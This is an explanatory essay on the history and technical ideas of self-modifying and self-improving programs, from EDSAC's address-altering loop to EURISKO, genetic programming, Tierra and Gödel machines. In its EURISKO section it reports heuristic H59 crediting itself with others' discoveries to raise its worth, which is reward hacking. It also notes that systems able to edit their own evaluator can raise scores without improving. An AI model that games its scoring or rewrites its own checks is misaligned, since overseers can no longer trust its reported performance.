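# Self-modifying and self-programming computers, and the prospect of machines that redesign themselves

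## What does it mean for a computer to change its own program?

A self-modifying computer changes its own program, the numbers inside its neural network, or its own circuits. Any such change counts as self-modification, whether or not it helps. Self-improvement is self-modification that raises performance on some stated measure. Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement in which a change the system keeps also makes it better at producing later changes. Programs that alter their own instructions are about as old as the modern computer. Programmers wrote them from the late 1940s, mostly because they had little choice on the machines of the time. In 2026, the systems described as self-modifying are largely AI agents that edit the software they run on, and how far they are from machines that could redesign themselves is an open question.

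### Instructions in the same memory as data

ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1945, could not change its own program. Its operators set up each problem with plugs, sockets and switches, as the Cambridge computer builder Maurice Wilkes recalled in *Computers Then and Now* (1967), and the machine's calculations could not alter those settings. Its internal storage held only 20 numbers.

In a 1945 draft report on EDVAC, ENIAC's planned successor, the mathematician John von Neumann described a different arrangement, in which instructions would sit in the same memory as the numbers they worked on. Haigh, Priestley and Rope note in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* that he proposed this tentatively, writing that it was "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". His reason was economy. The problems he cared about needed a very large memory for data, the code would take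 up little room by comparison, and one set of mechanisms could serve both. Wilkes remembered influential people objecting that mixing instructions and numbers "was going against nature". A team at IBM introduced the name "stored program" in 1949.

Storing instructions in memory as strings of digits made self-modification possible, because one instruction could then do arithmetic on another. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two designers, told a Harvard symposium in 1947 that this "transfers to the machine a burden which would otherwise fall upon the operator", who would have to write out every variation of a repeated instruction by hand. The British mathematician Alan Turing had reached the same idea through logic. His theoretical universal machine of 1936 reads a description of any other machine from its tape and imitates it, so it already handles a program as data. In his 1946 plan for a real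 computer, the ACE, Turing remarked that one could "pretend that the instructions were really numbers" (quoted in Hodges, 2007, *Alan Turing*).

### A loop that rewrites one of its own orders

EDSAC, which Wilkes's group built at Cambridge, was the first purpose-built stored-program computer to enter regular operation. Its store had 1,024 numbered locations of 17 binary digits each, and any location could hold either a number or an instruction, which its users called an order. In *Programming the EDSAC*, Herbert (2022) lists a complete program that adds five numbers. It stores the numbers 1 to 5 in locations 15 to 19 and the running total in location 14. The machine does its arithmetic in a register called the accumulator.

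| Location | Order | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | T 13 | Move the accumulator's contents to a scratch location and clear the accumulator |
| 1 | A 14 | Add the running total |
| 2 | A 15 | Add the next number on the list |
| 3 | T 14 | Store the new total and clear the accumulator |
| 4 | A 2 | Add the contents of location 2, which is the order "A 15" itself |
| 5 | A 12 | Add a constant that raises the address in that order by one |
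| 6 | U 2 | Write the altered order back to location 2, keeping a copy in the accumulator |
| 7 | S 20 | Subtract an end marker, the order "A 20" |
| 8 | G 0 | If the result is negative, go back to location 0 |

The orders in locations 4 to 6 modify the program. An EDSAC order consists of a five-digit binary code for the operation, a spare digit, a ten-digit address, and a last digit that marks a short or a long number. Read as a binary number, "A 15" is 114,718. Because the address starts in the second place from the right, adding 2 to the order raises the address by one, so 114,720 is "A 16".

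On the first pass the machine adds the 1 in location 15 to the total and changes the order "A 15" to "A 16". It then subtracts "A 20" from the new order, gets a negative result and repeats the loop. The total grows from 1 to 3, 6, 10 and 15. On the fifth pass the order becomes "A 20", the subtraction gives zero, and the machine leaves the loop, fetches the total and halts. Without changing the order in this way, the programmer would have needed a separate ADD order for every number on the list, in a store that had to hold both the orders and the list.

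The program modifies itself five times without improving. Its last pass takes the same nine orders as its first. The programmer foresaw every version of the order in location 2, and nothing in the program tests which version works better. The subtraction in location 7 tests only whether the list has run out. If anything, the program is worse after the run, because location 2 now holds "A 20" and a second run would add the end marker to the total as though it were a number on the list.

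### Why programmers gave it up

In 1949 the builders of the Manchester Mark 1 solved this problem in hardware by introducing the index register, a small separate store whose contents the machine adds to the address in an order as it carries the order out. A loop can then count upwards in the register while the order in memory stays "A 15". EDSAC's engineers later adopted the idea, and Herbert notes that they used the spare digit in the order format to switch it on.

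Early programmers also altered instructions for other purposes. To return from a subroutine (a block of code that several parts of a program share), an EDSAC program wrote a new jump instruction at the subroutine's end. According to a post on a historians' mailing list, *Message from Len Shustek re Stored Program*, the 1945 EDVAC design would have relied on altered addresses for loops and for choosing between two actions, but index registers and dedicated conditional jumps sharply reduced the need for such changes.

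Once self-modification was no longer necessary, programmers mostly abandoned it because of its drawbacks. A programmer reading the listing of the EDSAC loop sees "A 15" when the store may already hold "A 18". Someone has to restore the altered orders before a second run, and two users cannot safely share one copy. Kemp, in *EDSAC, David Wheeler and the Cambridge Connection*, says that a modern coder would disapprove of the practice. The University of Manchester's *Stored-program Computers* says that primitive hardware made self-modifying programs necessary and that people rarely use them today. Programmers still rely on the more general ability of one program to produce another, which is possible because a program in memory is data. Compilers do this whenever they translate a programmer's text into machine instructions.

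### Turing in 1947 and Good in 1951

In a lecture on the ACE to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, Turing considered programs that could change more than the addresses in their own instructions (typescript at King's College, Cambridge; printed in Copeland 2004, *The Essential Turing*). He asked his audience to suppose that a machine's initial "instruction tables", his term for programs, could modify themselves if good reason arose. After a while the instructions might have changed "out of all recognition" while the machine still did worthwhile calculations. It might even get the results its builders first wanted, but much more efficiently. Turing compared such a machine to "a pupil who had learnt much from his master" and had added much more by his own work, and he felt that one would then have to call it intelligent.

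The remark about efficiency distinguishes this machine from the EDSAC loop because it gives a measure by which the altered program is better than the original. Turing wanted a machine that could learn from experience. He said that letting it alter its own instructions would provide the mechanism, but that this "of course does not get us very far".

Other parts of the lecture suggest that he thought the machine needed more memory. He planned about 200,000 binary digits for the ACE, which he compared to the memory of a minnow, and he guessed that real progress would take a few million, even in a limited field such as chess. He also argued that the machine would need contact with human beings so that it could adapt to their standards, which means that it had to learn from something outside the program which changes were good. He liked chess partly because an opponent's moves would supply that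 contact automatically.

Turing expected programming to be automated like other routine work. Once a technique became stereotyped, someone could write instruction tables that let the computer do it alone, and he joked that programmers might defend their jobs with "well chosen gibberish". In a 1948 report he returned to programs that modify themselves, but broke off with a curt reference to the constitution of the United States. Hodges thinks he meant that the constitution contains the rules for its own amendment.

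In 1951 I. J. Good, a statistician who had been a codebreaker with Turing at Bletchley Park, reviewed a textbook on calculating machines for the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. He wrote that the threshold between a machine intellectually inferior to a man and one superior to him would probably be reached "if the machine could do its own programming" (quoted in full on the online quotation page *recursive self-improvement*). If Good meant writing programs that people ask for, AI systems already do a great deal of that. If he meant that the machine would write the program that governs its own behaviour, the condition is much harder to meet and to check. His better-known 1965 idea of a machine that designs better machines doesn't settle which he meant. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat that idea as a feedback process in the development of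 machines, which need not involve any single program rewriting its own code.

### What can be open to change

Turing and Good were thinking of a single changeable program in memory. A present-day AI system has several layers, and its builders can let some of them change while keeping others fixed.

The shallowest change is to stored data. Many current systems use a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train to predict text and that can also write and edit programs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Dynamic Cheatsheet, which gives an LLM a file of problem-solving strategies and updates the file after each task. The model reads the updated file on the next task, but the model itself does not change.

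A neural network can also change its weights, the numbers set by training. Developers usually freeze the weights when they release a model, so that it behaves the same way throughout its use. Some researchers leave some weights adjustable. For instance, an image classifier can keep adjusting them to the unlabelled pictures it receives after release, which helps when those pictures differ from the ones it was trained on.

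A system can also change its program code in the ordinary sense. An LLM by itself only produces text, so engineers surround it with a scaffold of conventional code, prompts and tools to make it an agent that can open files, run tests and correct its mistakes. The Self-Improving Coding Agent revises its own orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that directs the work. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites this as an example of a change that persists. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code of coding agents and keeps an archive of the results. Both systems treat a program as data, as EDSAC did, but an LLM determines the change instead of the constant in location 12.

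The improver is the part of a system that proposes and applies changes, and in some systems it can itself be changed. In a system called STOP, the improver is a program that uses an LLM to improve other programs, and STOP also runs it on the improver's own code. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) therefore uses STOP as an example of a self-referential method.

Architecture means the fixed plan of a system, and what the plan covers depends on the kind of system. An agent's software architecture is how its prompts, tools and steps fit together, and a method called ADAS searches over such designs by writing them as code. A neural network's architecture is the number and arrangement of its layers, which a search program can vary and test. Changing a network's layout is more fundamental than changing its weights, because the old weights may no longer fit the new layout.

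Hardware can be open to change as well. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic circuits a user can rewire by loading a new configuration, so a program that writes configurations can alter the circuits that do the computing.

The last layer is the evaluator, which is the test, benchmark, proof or person that determines whether a change is kept, together with the goal it represents. In the Gödel machine, a theoretical design, the evaluator is a mathematical proof. In most practical systems, it is a set of scored test problems. Robot-learning researchers often write the score as a small program, called the reward code, and train the robot's control policy to increase it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that revises its own reward code, keeps the revision and trains the next policy on it. Once a system can change its evaluator,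 a rising score is no longer enough to show that the system has improved, because it may have changed how it is scored.

### When one change helps to make the next

A system can be open in several of these layers and still improve in a non-recursive way. Niu and colleagues count a system as recursive if a change it has kept alters how it comes up with its next improvement. Such a system proposes a change, evaluates it, keeps it if it succeeds, and lets the changed version take part in the next round.

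FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do not meet that test. Both repeatedly generate programs, score them and keep the good ones, but the rules for proposing and selecting programs stay largely fixed. An agent that edits its own scaffold comes closer, because the edited agent does the next round of editing. Hyperagents, a design in which one agent does the tasks and a second tries to improve the first, comes closer still because both agents can be changed.

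The borders between these categories are not entirely firm. Niu and colleagues place STOP with the self-modifying agents and caution that such systems may still depend on a fixed procedure for generating and judging changes, whereas *What Improves, Who Drives It* stresses that STOP edits its own improver. Both descriptions are accurate. STOP's improver is code that calls an LLM, and STOP can edit the code but not the LLM, so how recursive the system looks depends on whether one regards the code or the LLM as doing the improving.

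The test also has a gap, because it counts any kept change that affects how the next improvement is produced, even if the effect is harmful. An edit may raise an agent's benchmark score but leave the agent worse at making further edits. Niu and colleagues warn that the agent with the top score today may produce weaker successors than a lower-scoring one would. They point to the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the quality of its descendants.

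Two works of October 2026 give the missing word, "better", a meaning an experimenter could measure. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) deals with robots that learn from repairing their own failures, and it sets two conditions. First, what the improver has retained from earlier repairs must make it better at its job, which means that on new failures its procedures teach matched learners more effectively than those of its earlier version. Second, the improved improver must help to produce its own next improvement. To check the second condition, the experimenter gives the improver a new set of repair histories and has it revise itself twice, once with its acquired knowledge in use and once with that knowledge frozen. The revision made with the knowledge in use must perform better than both the other revision and the improver it started from. If the two revisions perform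 equally well, any improvement came from the new data and not from the earlier learning.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) measures effort instead. A successor shows recursive gain if it can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than the system that produced it needed, or a greater improvement with the same resources. By that criterion, a system whose benchmark score rises by the same amount every month, with the same work each time, does not show recursive gain.

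## Can a program find a better program by trial and error?

In the late 1950s, Arthur Samuel and Richard Friedberg each used an IBM 704 to try to improve programs by trial and error, keeping the changes that did well in a test. Samuel's program changed the numbers in a formula and learned to play checkers better than he could, while Friedberg's changed its own instructions and did worse than blind guessing. Later researchers had more success with changes to code, largely because they wrote the code in forms that random changes were less likely to break.

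### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's program, which he described in the *IBM Journal* in 1959, chose its moves by looking ahead. It followed the possible moves and replies to a depth of at least three and at most 20, and gave each position it reached a score. The score was a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f measures a feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move or who controls the centre of the board, and its coefficient w sets how much that measure counts. The program then worked backwards from the scored positions, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine, and played the move with the best outcome.

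Learning meant adjusting the coefficients. A win or a loss at the end of a game gives very little information about any one of them, so Samuel found a way to learn from every move. The program scored the current position twice, once directly with the formula and once by looking ahead and carrying the later scores back. The difference between the two was its estimate of the formula's error. Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), admired this device and the way Samuel averaged the results. The program updated a running correlation c with each new result Z by the rule

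new c = (1 − 1/N) × old c + (1/N) × Z

where N was 16 for the first 16 results, 32 up to the 32nd, and so on until it reached 256 and stayed there. An early result therefore moved the estimate by a sixteenth of its value, and a late one by only 1/256.

Samuel's checkers program could beat him after eight or ten hours of machine play. He had given it the rules and a list of measures for judging positions, which he knew to be incomplete and partly redundant, without their correct weights or signs. But he fixed the most important term himself, telling the program that having more pieces than the opponent was good and that a king was worth one and a half ordinary pieces. He noted that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers and could only learn to play it better and better.

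The program measurably improved itself, but its instructions, including the ones for learning, stayed as Samuel had written them. Better coefficients helped it learn only by giving it more accurate scores to learn from.

### Friedberg's learning machine

Friedberg was a Harvard medical student who spent the summer of 1957 at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie. He wanted a machine that could perform tasks without being given a precise method. He used the 704 to simulate a very simple computer, which he named Herman, as well as a "Teacher" that judged Herman's results and a "Learner" that altered Herman's program.

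Herman's program always had 64 instructions and worked on 64 bits of data. Each instruction was 14 bits long, with two for the operation and six for each of two addresses. The Learner kept two candidate instructions for every location, one active and one in reserve. The Teacher supplied input bits, let the program run, and checked whether the right answer had appeared in the right place. If it had, every active instruction received credit. After failures, the Learner compared the records of the two candidates at a location and put the one with the better record into the program. It also occasionally replaced a candidate with a new random instruction.

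The tasks were tiny. In one, Herman had to compute the AND of two digits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and put the result in an assigned location. The machine learned to solve a few problems of this kind, but according to Minsky it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance, which would mean writing 64 new random instructions for every attempt and remembering nothing. "I am not satisfied by the way it came about," Friedberg told the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson in *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*. He thought he was only as close to his ultimate goal as the discoverer of static on a comb had been to radio.

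In the 1959 sequel, *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North changed how the Learner generated and credited instructions, and started some runs with a few useful instructions already in place. With these changes, the machine did only a little worse than chance. They also found that machines with the scoring mechanism generally did better than machines without it, and concluded that grading individual instructions could help a machine learn.

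Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement had simply made the Learner take larger steps, which brought its behavior, and so its results, closer to pure chance. He would not accept that the learning mechanism worked until the machine beat chance. The comparison with unscored machines does show that the grading carried some information, but a learner that does worse than random guessing has no practical use.

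The sequel's clearest success came from dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty, without any crediting. Suppose random search takes 100,000 attempts to find the instructions for one small task and the same for another. A search that has to get both right at once needs about 100,000 × 100,000, or ten billion, attempts. A search that can solve the first task, keep the answer and then turn to the second needs about 200,000, but someone has to know how to divide the problem.

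### Why random changes to code rarely help

Herman's 64 instructions of 14 binary digits each make 896 digits, so there are 2⁸⁹⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁶⁹, possible programs. By comparison, Samuel estimated that a complete exploration of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices.

Pure chance could find solutions despite the size of the space, because a simple task may depend on only one or two of the 64 instructions, and the others can be almost anything that does no damage. A random instruction has a 1 in 16,384 (2¹⁴) chance of matching a particular one. Two particular instructions come up together once in about 268 million attempts, and three once in about 4.4 trillion. The odds are better when several different instructions or locations would serve equally well, but they worsen by a large factor with each further instruction that a task requires. Blind search can therefore find trivial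 programs but fails on those only a little more complex.

A learner is supposed to improve by building on partial success. Minsky described the usual method as hill-climbing, in which the machine tries small changes in every direction and moves towards whichever gives the best result. This works for the coefficients in a checkers program because raising one slightly changes the scores slightly, and the program can check whether they have become more accurate.

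Programs seldom behave like that. In the EDSAC loop that adds the numbers 1 to 5, flipping one binary digit of the order "T 14" in location 3 turns it into "T 15". The machine then never updates the running total, and the answer is 0 instead of 15. Flipping one digit of the end marker "A 20" can turn it into "A 16", and the machine then stops after a single pass with the answer 1. Both programs are one digit away from a correct one, but a test that checks only whether the answer is right rejects them along with every program that produces nonsense.

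A small change to a program usually makes either no difference to its performance or a very large one. Minsky called this the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest. When performance stays the same, the search can't tell whether it is getting closer to a better program. This also explains how Friedberg's machine could do worse than chance. It changed one instruction at a time, so it kept testing nearly the same program and most tests repeated what earlier ones had shown, whereas a new random program would at least have been different.

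The second obstacle was what Minsky called the credit-assignment problem. Samuel's program could judge the terms in its formula more or less separately, because each term added its own amount to the score. Instructions cannot be judged this way, because the value of each depends on the others. An instruction to store a result is useful only if earlier instructions have computed the right result, and in a failing program it gets a bad record even if it is necessary. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines, and that Friedberg's scheme had no way of finding these groups.

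### EURISKO, a program that edited its own rules of thumb

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, came to the problem after an earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician), had worked surprisingly well. AM, the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis, started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. It modified and combined concepts to arrive at arithmetic, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. After about 200 discoveries, the proportion of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent. Lenat said in an interview for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) that AM turned to "silly things", such as numbers that were both odd and even.

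Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) attributes both AM's success and its decline to the length of its code. AM stored each concept as a short test written in the programming language LISP. The test for a "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that each of its members was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gave a test for another sensible concept, a list of lists. LISP has close ties to mathematics, so useful concepts tend to be short expressions in it, and a small edit to one often produces another. As AM ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its edits stopped producing anything worthwhile.

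EURISKO, the successor, was meant to avoid this by finding new heuristics to suit the new concepts. Lenat first let the old heuristics edit one another, and "time after time, the results were terrible". Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, some more than a page of LISP long, and random edits broke them just as they had broken Herman's programs. Over six years Lenat divided the two parts into dozens of smaller "slots", each with a narrow purpose, such as printing a result or defining a new concept. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. EURISKO could then predict fairly well what belonged in each slot, and its edits began to produce useful rules again.

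In one of Lenat's examples, EURISKO edited a heuristic numbered H12. H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic was to try generalising anything with a record like that. EURISKO therefore replaced an AND with an OR in the condition that determined when H12 might apply. The new version was considered much more often but was useful no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One that survived later trials was a rule never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Keeping a rule like this affects how the program makes later changes, so it meets the basic test for recursive self-improvement, though on a very small scale.

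EURISKO had less success with ordinary program code. It had descriptions of about half of its own functions, and it found that a fast equality test called EQ could sometimes replace a slower one called EQUAL. Most of the replacements it made in its own code introduced bugs, though an occasional one was an improvement. Lenat had also represented the program's main control loop as data so that EURISKO could rewrite it, but he reported that attempts to do so had "always resulted in bugs". He compared a large program to thousands of pieces in an unstable equilibrium, which almost any random push will upset.

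The program also learned to exploit its own scoring. Every concept and heuristic had a "worth" between 0 and 1,000, and H59, an early heuristic that EURISKO had written, quickly rose to 999. Lenat watched it closely and found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Researchers now call this reward hacking. The heuristics could modify all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat added, so he eventually put a small part of the program where they could not change it.

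### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known achievement was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game whose players spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a reasonable starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO varied the fleet, simulated battles, and looked for rules that explained why the winning design won, which it then used to guide the next variations. According to Johnson, it ran about 10,000 battles, and Lenat put the computing time at 1,300 hours.

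EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. The typical opponent at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 big, agile ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle EURISKO lost 50 ships and the opponent lost 19, which left 46 ships against one. EURISKO won the tournament, and most of its opponents resigned early.

Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes in the rules and little that would apply to real navies. For example, a hit on the crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and put 101 aboard, so the first such hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but EURISKO won again with a different fleet. The organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if it won a third time.

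People disagree about how much of this was the program's doing. Each morning Lenat read through the night's results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a later online post, called the feat "somewhat of a mystery" because Lenat had not released the source code. It added that his later work based on EURISKO did not seem to have had any other practical benefit, and proposed trying to repeat the win with known methods.

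The computer must have contributed a good deal, since nobody connected with the project had played the game before the first tournament. It is harder to tell whether the learned heuristics contributed much. Simulating thousands of battles and keeping the winner each time might have produced a strong fleet without them. The best evidence for the heuristics comes from 1982, when the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough in the first year. EURISKO managed it in 1982 with the help of general heuristics it had kept from 1981, such as one that favoured nearly extreme designs over fully extreme ones. Earlier learning seems to have made later learning quicker, but Lenat had also gained a year's experience, and he reported no run without the old heuristics.

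Douglas Lenat compared random and guided mutation when his program EURISKO simulated the evolution of animals. Random mutation produced almost no progress, but progress was rapid once heuristics guided the mutations, for instance by changing traits together if they had proved useful together.

### Genetic programming

John Koza, also at Stanford, developed a method that left out the heuristics and relied on a large population of programs, which he described in his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*. Each program is a tree, in which every branching point is an operation and every tip is a number or an input. The computer starts with hundreds or thousands of random trees, scores them all, and breeds the next generation mainly from the better ones. It does this mainly by crossover, which swaps a branch of one parent with a branch of another.

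As a small example, suppose the target is the formula x² + x + 1, and the computer scores programs by adding up their errors at x = 0, 1 and 2. One parent is x × x + 1, a tree with a plus sign at the root, x × x on one branch and 1 on the other. The other parent is (x + 1) × 3. If crossover swaps the 1 in the first parent with the branch (x + 1) in the second, it produces two children.

| Program | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | Total error |
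|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: x² + x + 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| First parent: x × x + 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Second parent: (x + 1) × 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| First child: x × x + (x + 1) | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Second child: 1 × 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The first child is exactly right. Each parent has five places to cut, which makes 25 possible exchanges, and three of them produce the target. The other two put x + 1 in place of one of the x's in x × x, which gives x² + x + 1 in another form. Although these parents were chosen to make the example work, most of the other exchanges are useless. Exchanging x × x for the 3, for example, gives 3 + 1 and (x + 1) × x × x, each with a total error of 7.

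Genetic programming partly solves both of Friedberg's problems. The score is graded, so a formula that is nearly right beats one that is far off, and the search can improve gradually. Crossover moves whole branches, the kind of working group that Minsky thought should receive the credit. In 1961 he had pointed to crossing-over in biology as a highly specialised mechanism for keeping useful groups of genes together. Any branch also fits anywhere in a tree like this one, so the children are always valid programs, though not necessarily good ones.

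### Tierra

Samuel, Lenat and Koza each gave their programs a score to raise, but other researchers wanted to see what would evolve without one. *From Idea to Reality* recounts how Nils Barricelli, a physics lecturer in Oslo, began by hand, filling a row of squares on graph paper with whole numbers that copied themselves. At each step, a number n appeared again n places away, and where two numbers collided, a different number took the square. Barricelli was disappointed that such numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers", so he changed the rules to let a number reproduce only with the help of another. Groups of numbers emerged that copied themselves together. In 1953 he began studying these groups on von Neumann's computer at Princeton, where they competed, evolved and suffered from parasites. These were the first computer experiments with artificial evolution.

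Thomas Ray, an ecologist, did this with actual programs around 1990. In his system, Tierra, each program's only job was to copy itself into free memory. The computer introduced occasional errors and removed old programs when space ran out. Programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants, as *More Recent Developments* explains, and there was no other test for survival.

Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long and needed 839 steps to copy itself. Evolution eventually produced a 22-instruction program that copied itself in 146 steps, nearly six times faster. Parasites of about 45 instructions also appeared. They had lost the code for copying and ran their neighbours' copying code instead.

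Random changes succeeded here partly because Ray had designed the machine language to tolerate them. It had only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses, so a random change could not turn a reference to location 14 into a reference to location 15, as it could in an EDSAC order. A Tierra program instead jumped to the nearest stretch of code with a matching pattern, much as molecules in a cell bind to each other by shape.

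### Why the improvement levelled off

Tierra's programs became shorter and faster, but they did not become steadily more capable. *More Recent Developments* reports that, across the field, artificial evolution tends to settle into a more or less stable state after an initial burst of activity, and that no system had matched the continuing inventiveness of life on Earth.

Part of the reason is what these systems reward. Once a Tierra program is close to the shortest that can copy itself, it has little room left to improve at copying. Lenat similarly argued that a discovery program that tests its ideas in a simulation of Newton's physics may rediscover Newton's laws but cannot get to Einstein's. The rules of Traveller likewise limited how good EURISKO's fleets could be.

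The methods of making changes also stop working as programs grow. AM ran into trouble when its definitions reached half a page, and programs in genetic programming tend to fill up with code that does nothing, so more and more exchanges of code have no effect. In most of these systems, the procedure for making changes is fixed and doesn't improve with practice. EURISKO could change its procedure, but in about 500 hours of work on mathematics it produced only 11 valuable new heuristics, and none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

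*AutoML-Zero* (2020) started with empty programs and used random edits and selection to discover methods of machine learning, including neural networks and a way to train them. Good programs were very rare in its enormous search space, so the result counts against the claim that chance can find only trivial code. Much of the earlier experience still applies, though, since the programs were short sequences of mathematical operations and the score was graded. The system also recognised when a new program did the same thing as an old one written differently, and skipped testing it, which made the search four times faster. That saving suggests that many random edits make no difference to what a program does.

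Other defenders argue that changes without effect can still help. A program can collect several of them by chance until one more change makes the whole set useful, as happens in biology. This suggests that a very long search will sometimes get off a mesa, but not that it will do so quickly.

Later systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve replaced the random edits with proposals from an LLM. A model trained on a great deal of human code usually proposes code that runs and is relevant to the task. It can also change several lines together, such as a variable and every place that uses it, whereas random edits would have to make all those changes at once by luck. This allows steps that are large enough to get off a mesa but aren't random. The LLM guides mutation much as EURISKO's heuristics did, with far broader knowledge. Unlike those heuristics, a frozen model doesn't change during the search,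 so it can use earlier results only if the system includes them in its next prompt.

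## Can a program prove that a change to itself is an improvement?

A program can prove that some changes to itself are improvements if it has a precise goal and a formal description of its code, hardware and surroundings. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after finding such a proof. In principle, the proof covers a change's effect on all later changes as well as on the task. However, few useful changes have short proofs, and a proof may not hold for the real machine if the formal description is wrong. A theorem of logic also limits how far a program can rely on proofs produced by its successors.

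### Keeping the changes that speed up reward

Six years earlier, Schmidhuber had used measurement instead of proof. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes the success-story algorithm, which is for a learner that collects reward over a single life, so it cannot go back and try two versions of itself under the same conditions. The learner's policy is the set of adjustable values that determine its next action. Changing the policy is itself an action and takes time like any other.

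Before each change, the learner saves the old values. From time to time it checks its record, and if the record is good it adds a checkpoint, which notes the time and the total reward R so far. Let t be the present and t₁, t₂, … the times of the surviving checkpoints. The changes made since those checkpoints stand only if

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

The average reward per unit of time must be higher since the first checkpoint, t₁, than since the start of the learner's life, higher still since the second, t₂, and so on. The learner tests the latest checkpoint first. If the rate since then is no higher than the rate since the previous checkpoint, it undoes every change made since the latest checkpoint, deletes that checkpoint and repeats the test on the remaining ones.

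Suppose there are checkpoints at times 100, 200 and 300, when the total reward stood at 10, 30 and 60. At time 400 the learner checks again. The table gives its average reward rates for three possible totals.

| Rate measured from | Total reward 100 | Total reward 80 | Total reward 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.165 |
| Time 100 | 0.30 | 0.233 | 0.187 |
| Time 200 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
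| Time 300 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

With a total of 100, the rates rise down the column and the learner keeps every change. With 80, the rate since time 300 is lower than the rate since time 200, so the learner undoes the changes it made after time 300 and keeps the rest. With 66, it also undoes the changes it made between times 200 and 300, because 0.18 is less than 0.187. Those changes had brought in 30 units of reward in 100 steps, more than any before them. The learner loses them because the algorithm evaluates each change by everything that happens afterwards, including the effects of a later mistake or a worsening environment.

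Counting this way gives a change credit for the rewards of better changes it helped make possible, even if it earned little by itself. The procedure for making changes can also be part of the policy, so the learner can keep a change to how it learns if reward then comes in faster.

In one version, the learner searched for short programs to solve a series of increasingly complex problems in an environment it could only partly observe. After each success, it made the instructions in the successful program more likely to be chosen again. With ten equally likely instructions and a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of the successful instruction at a given position in the program rises from 0.1 to 0.19, and each of the others falls to 0.09. Schmidhuber and colleagues reported that this greatly shortened the searches.

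They also acknowledged that the algorithm does not guarantee the best policy or any particular speed of improvement, and that a learner that never changes anything satisfies the inequality trivially. The learner also has only one history to judge by, and directly testing what a behaviour is worth over a whole life would take the whole life. Schmidhuber turned to proofs because checking a finished proof takes very little time.

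### The parts of a Gödel machine

The starting program of a Gödel machine has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for useful changes to the whole program, including the proof searcher.

The searcher builds proofs from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Hardware axioms state how each instruction changes the memory. For example, the address of the next instruction goes up by one unless a particular bit signals a jump. Reward axioms give the penalty for each instruction and the value of each input, for instance that total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Environment axioms limit how the world can respond to the machine's actions. They may require only that the world follow some computable probability distribution. Other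 axioms supply ordinary arithmetic and probability theory, the initial contents of memory, and the goal.

The initial contents of memory include the program, so the program contains a description of itself. This isn't circular, because a program can print its own text.

The goal is a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to the machine's situation. Schmidhuber's main example is the reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

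u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its surroundings, r is the reward at each moment and T is the end of the machine's life. E_μ is the average over possible futures, weighted by a probability distribution μ that the environment axioms allow. The builders can choose a different formula, such as the worst-case reward.

The searcher produces proofs by running small programs called proof techniques. These programs can add a line to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording the current contents of part of the memory, so every proof they produce is valid.

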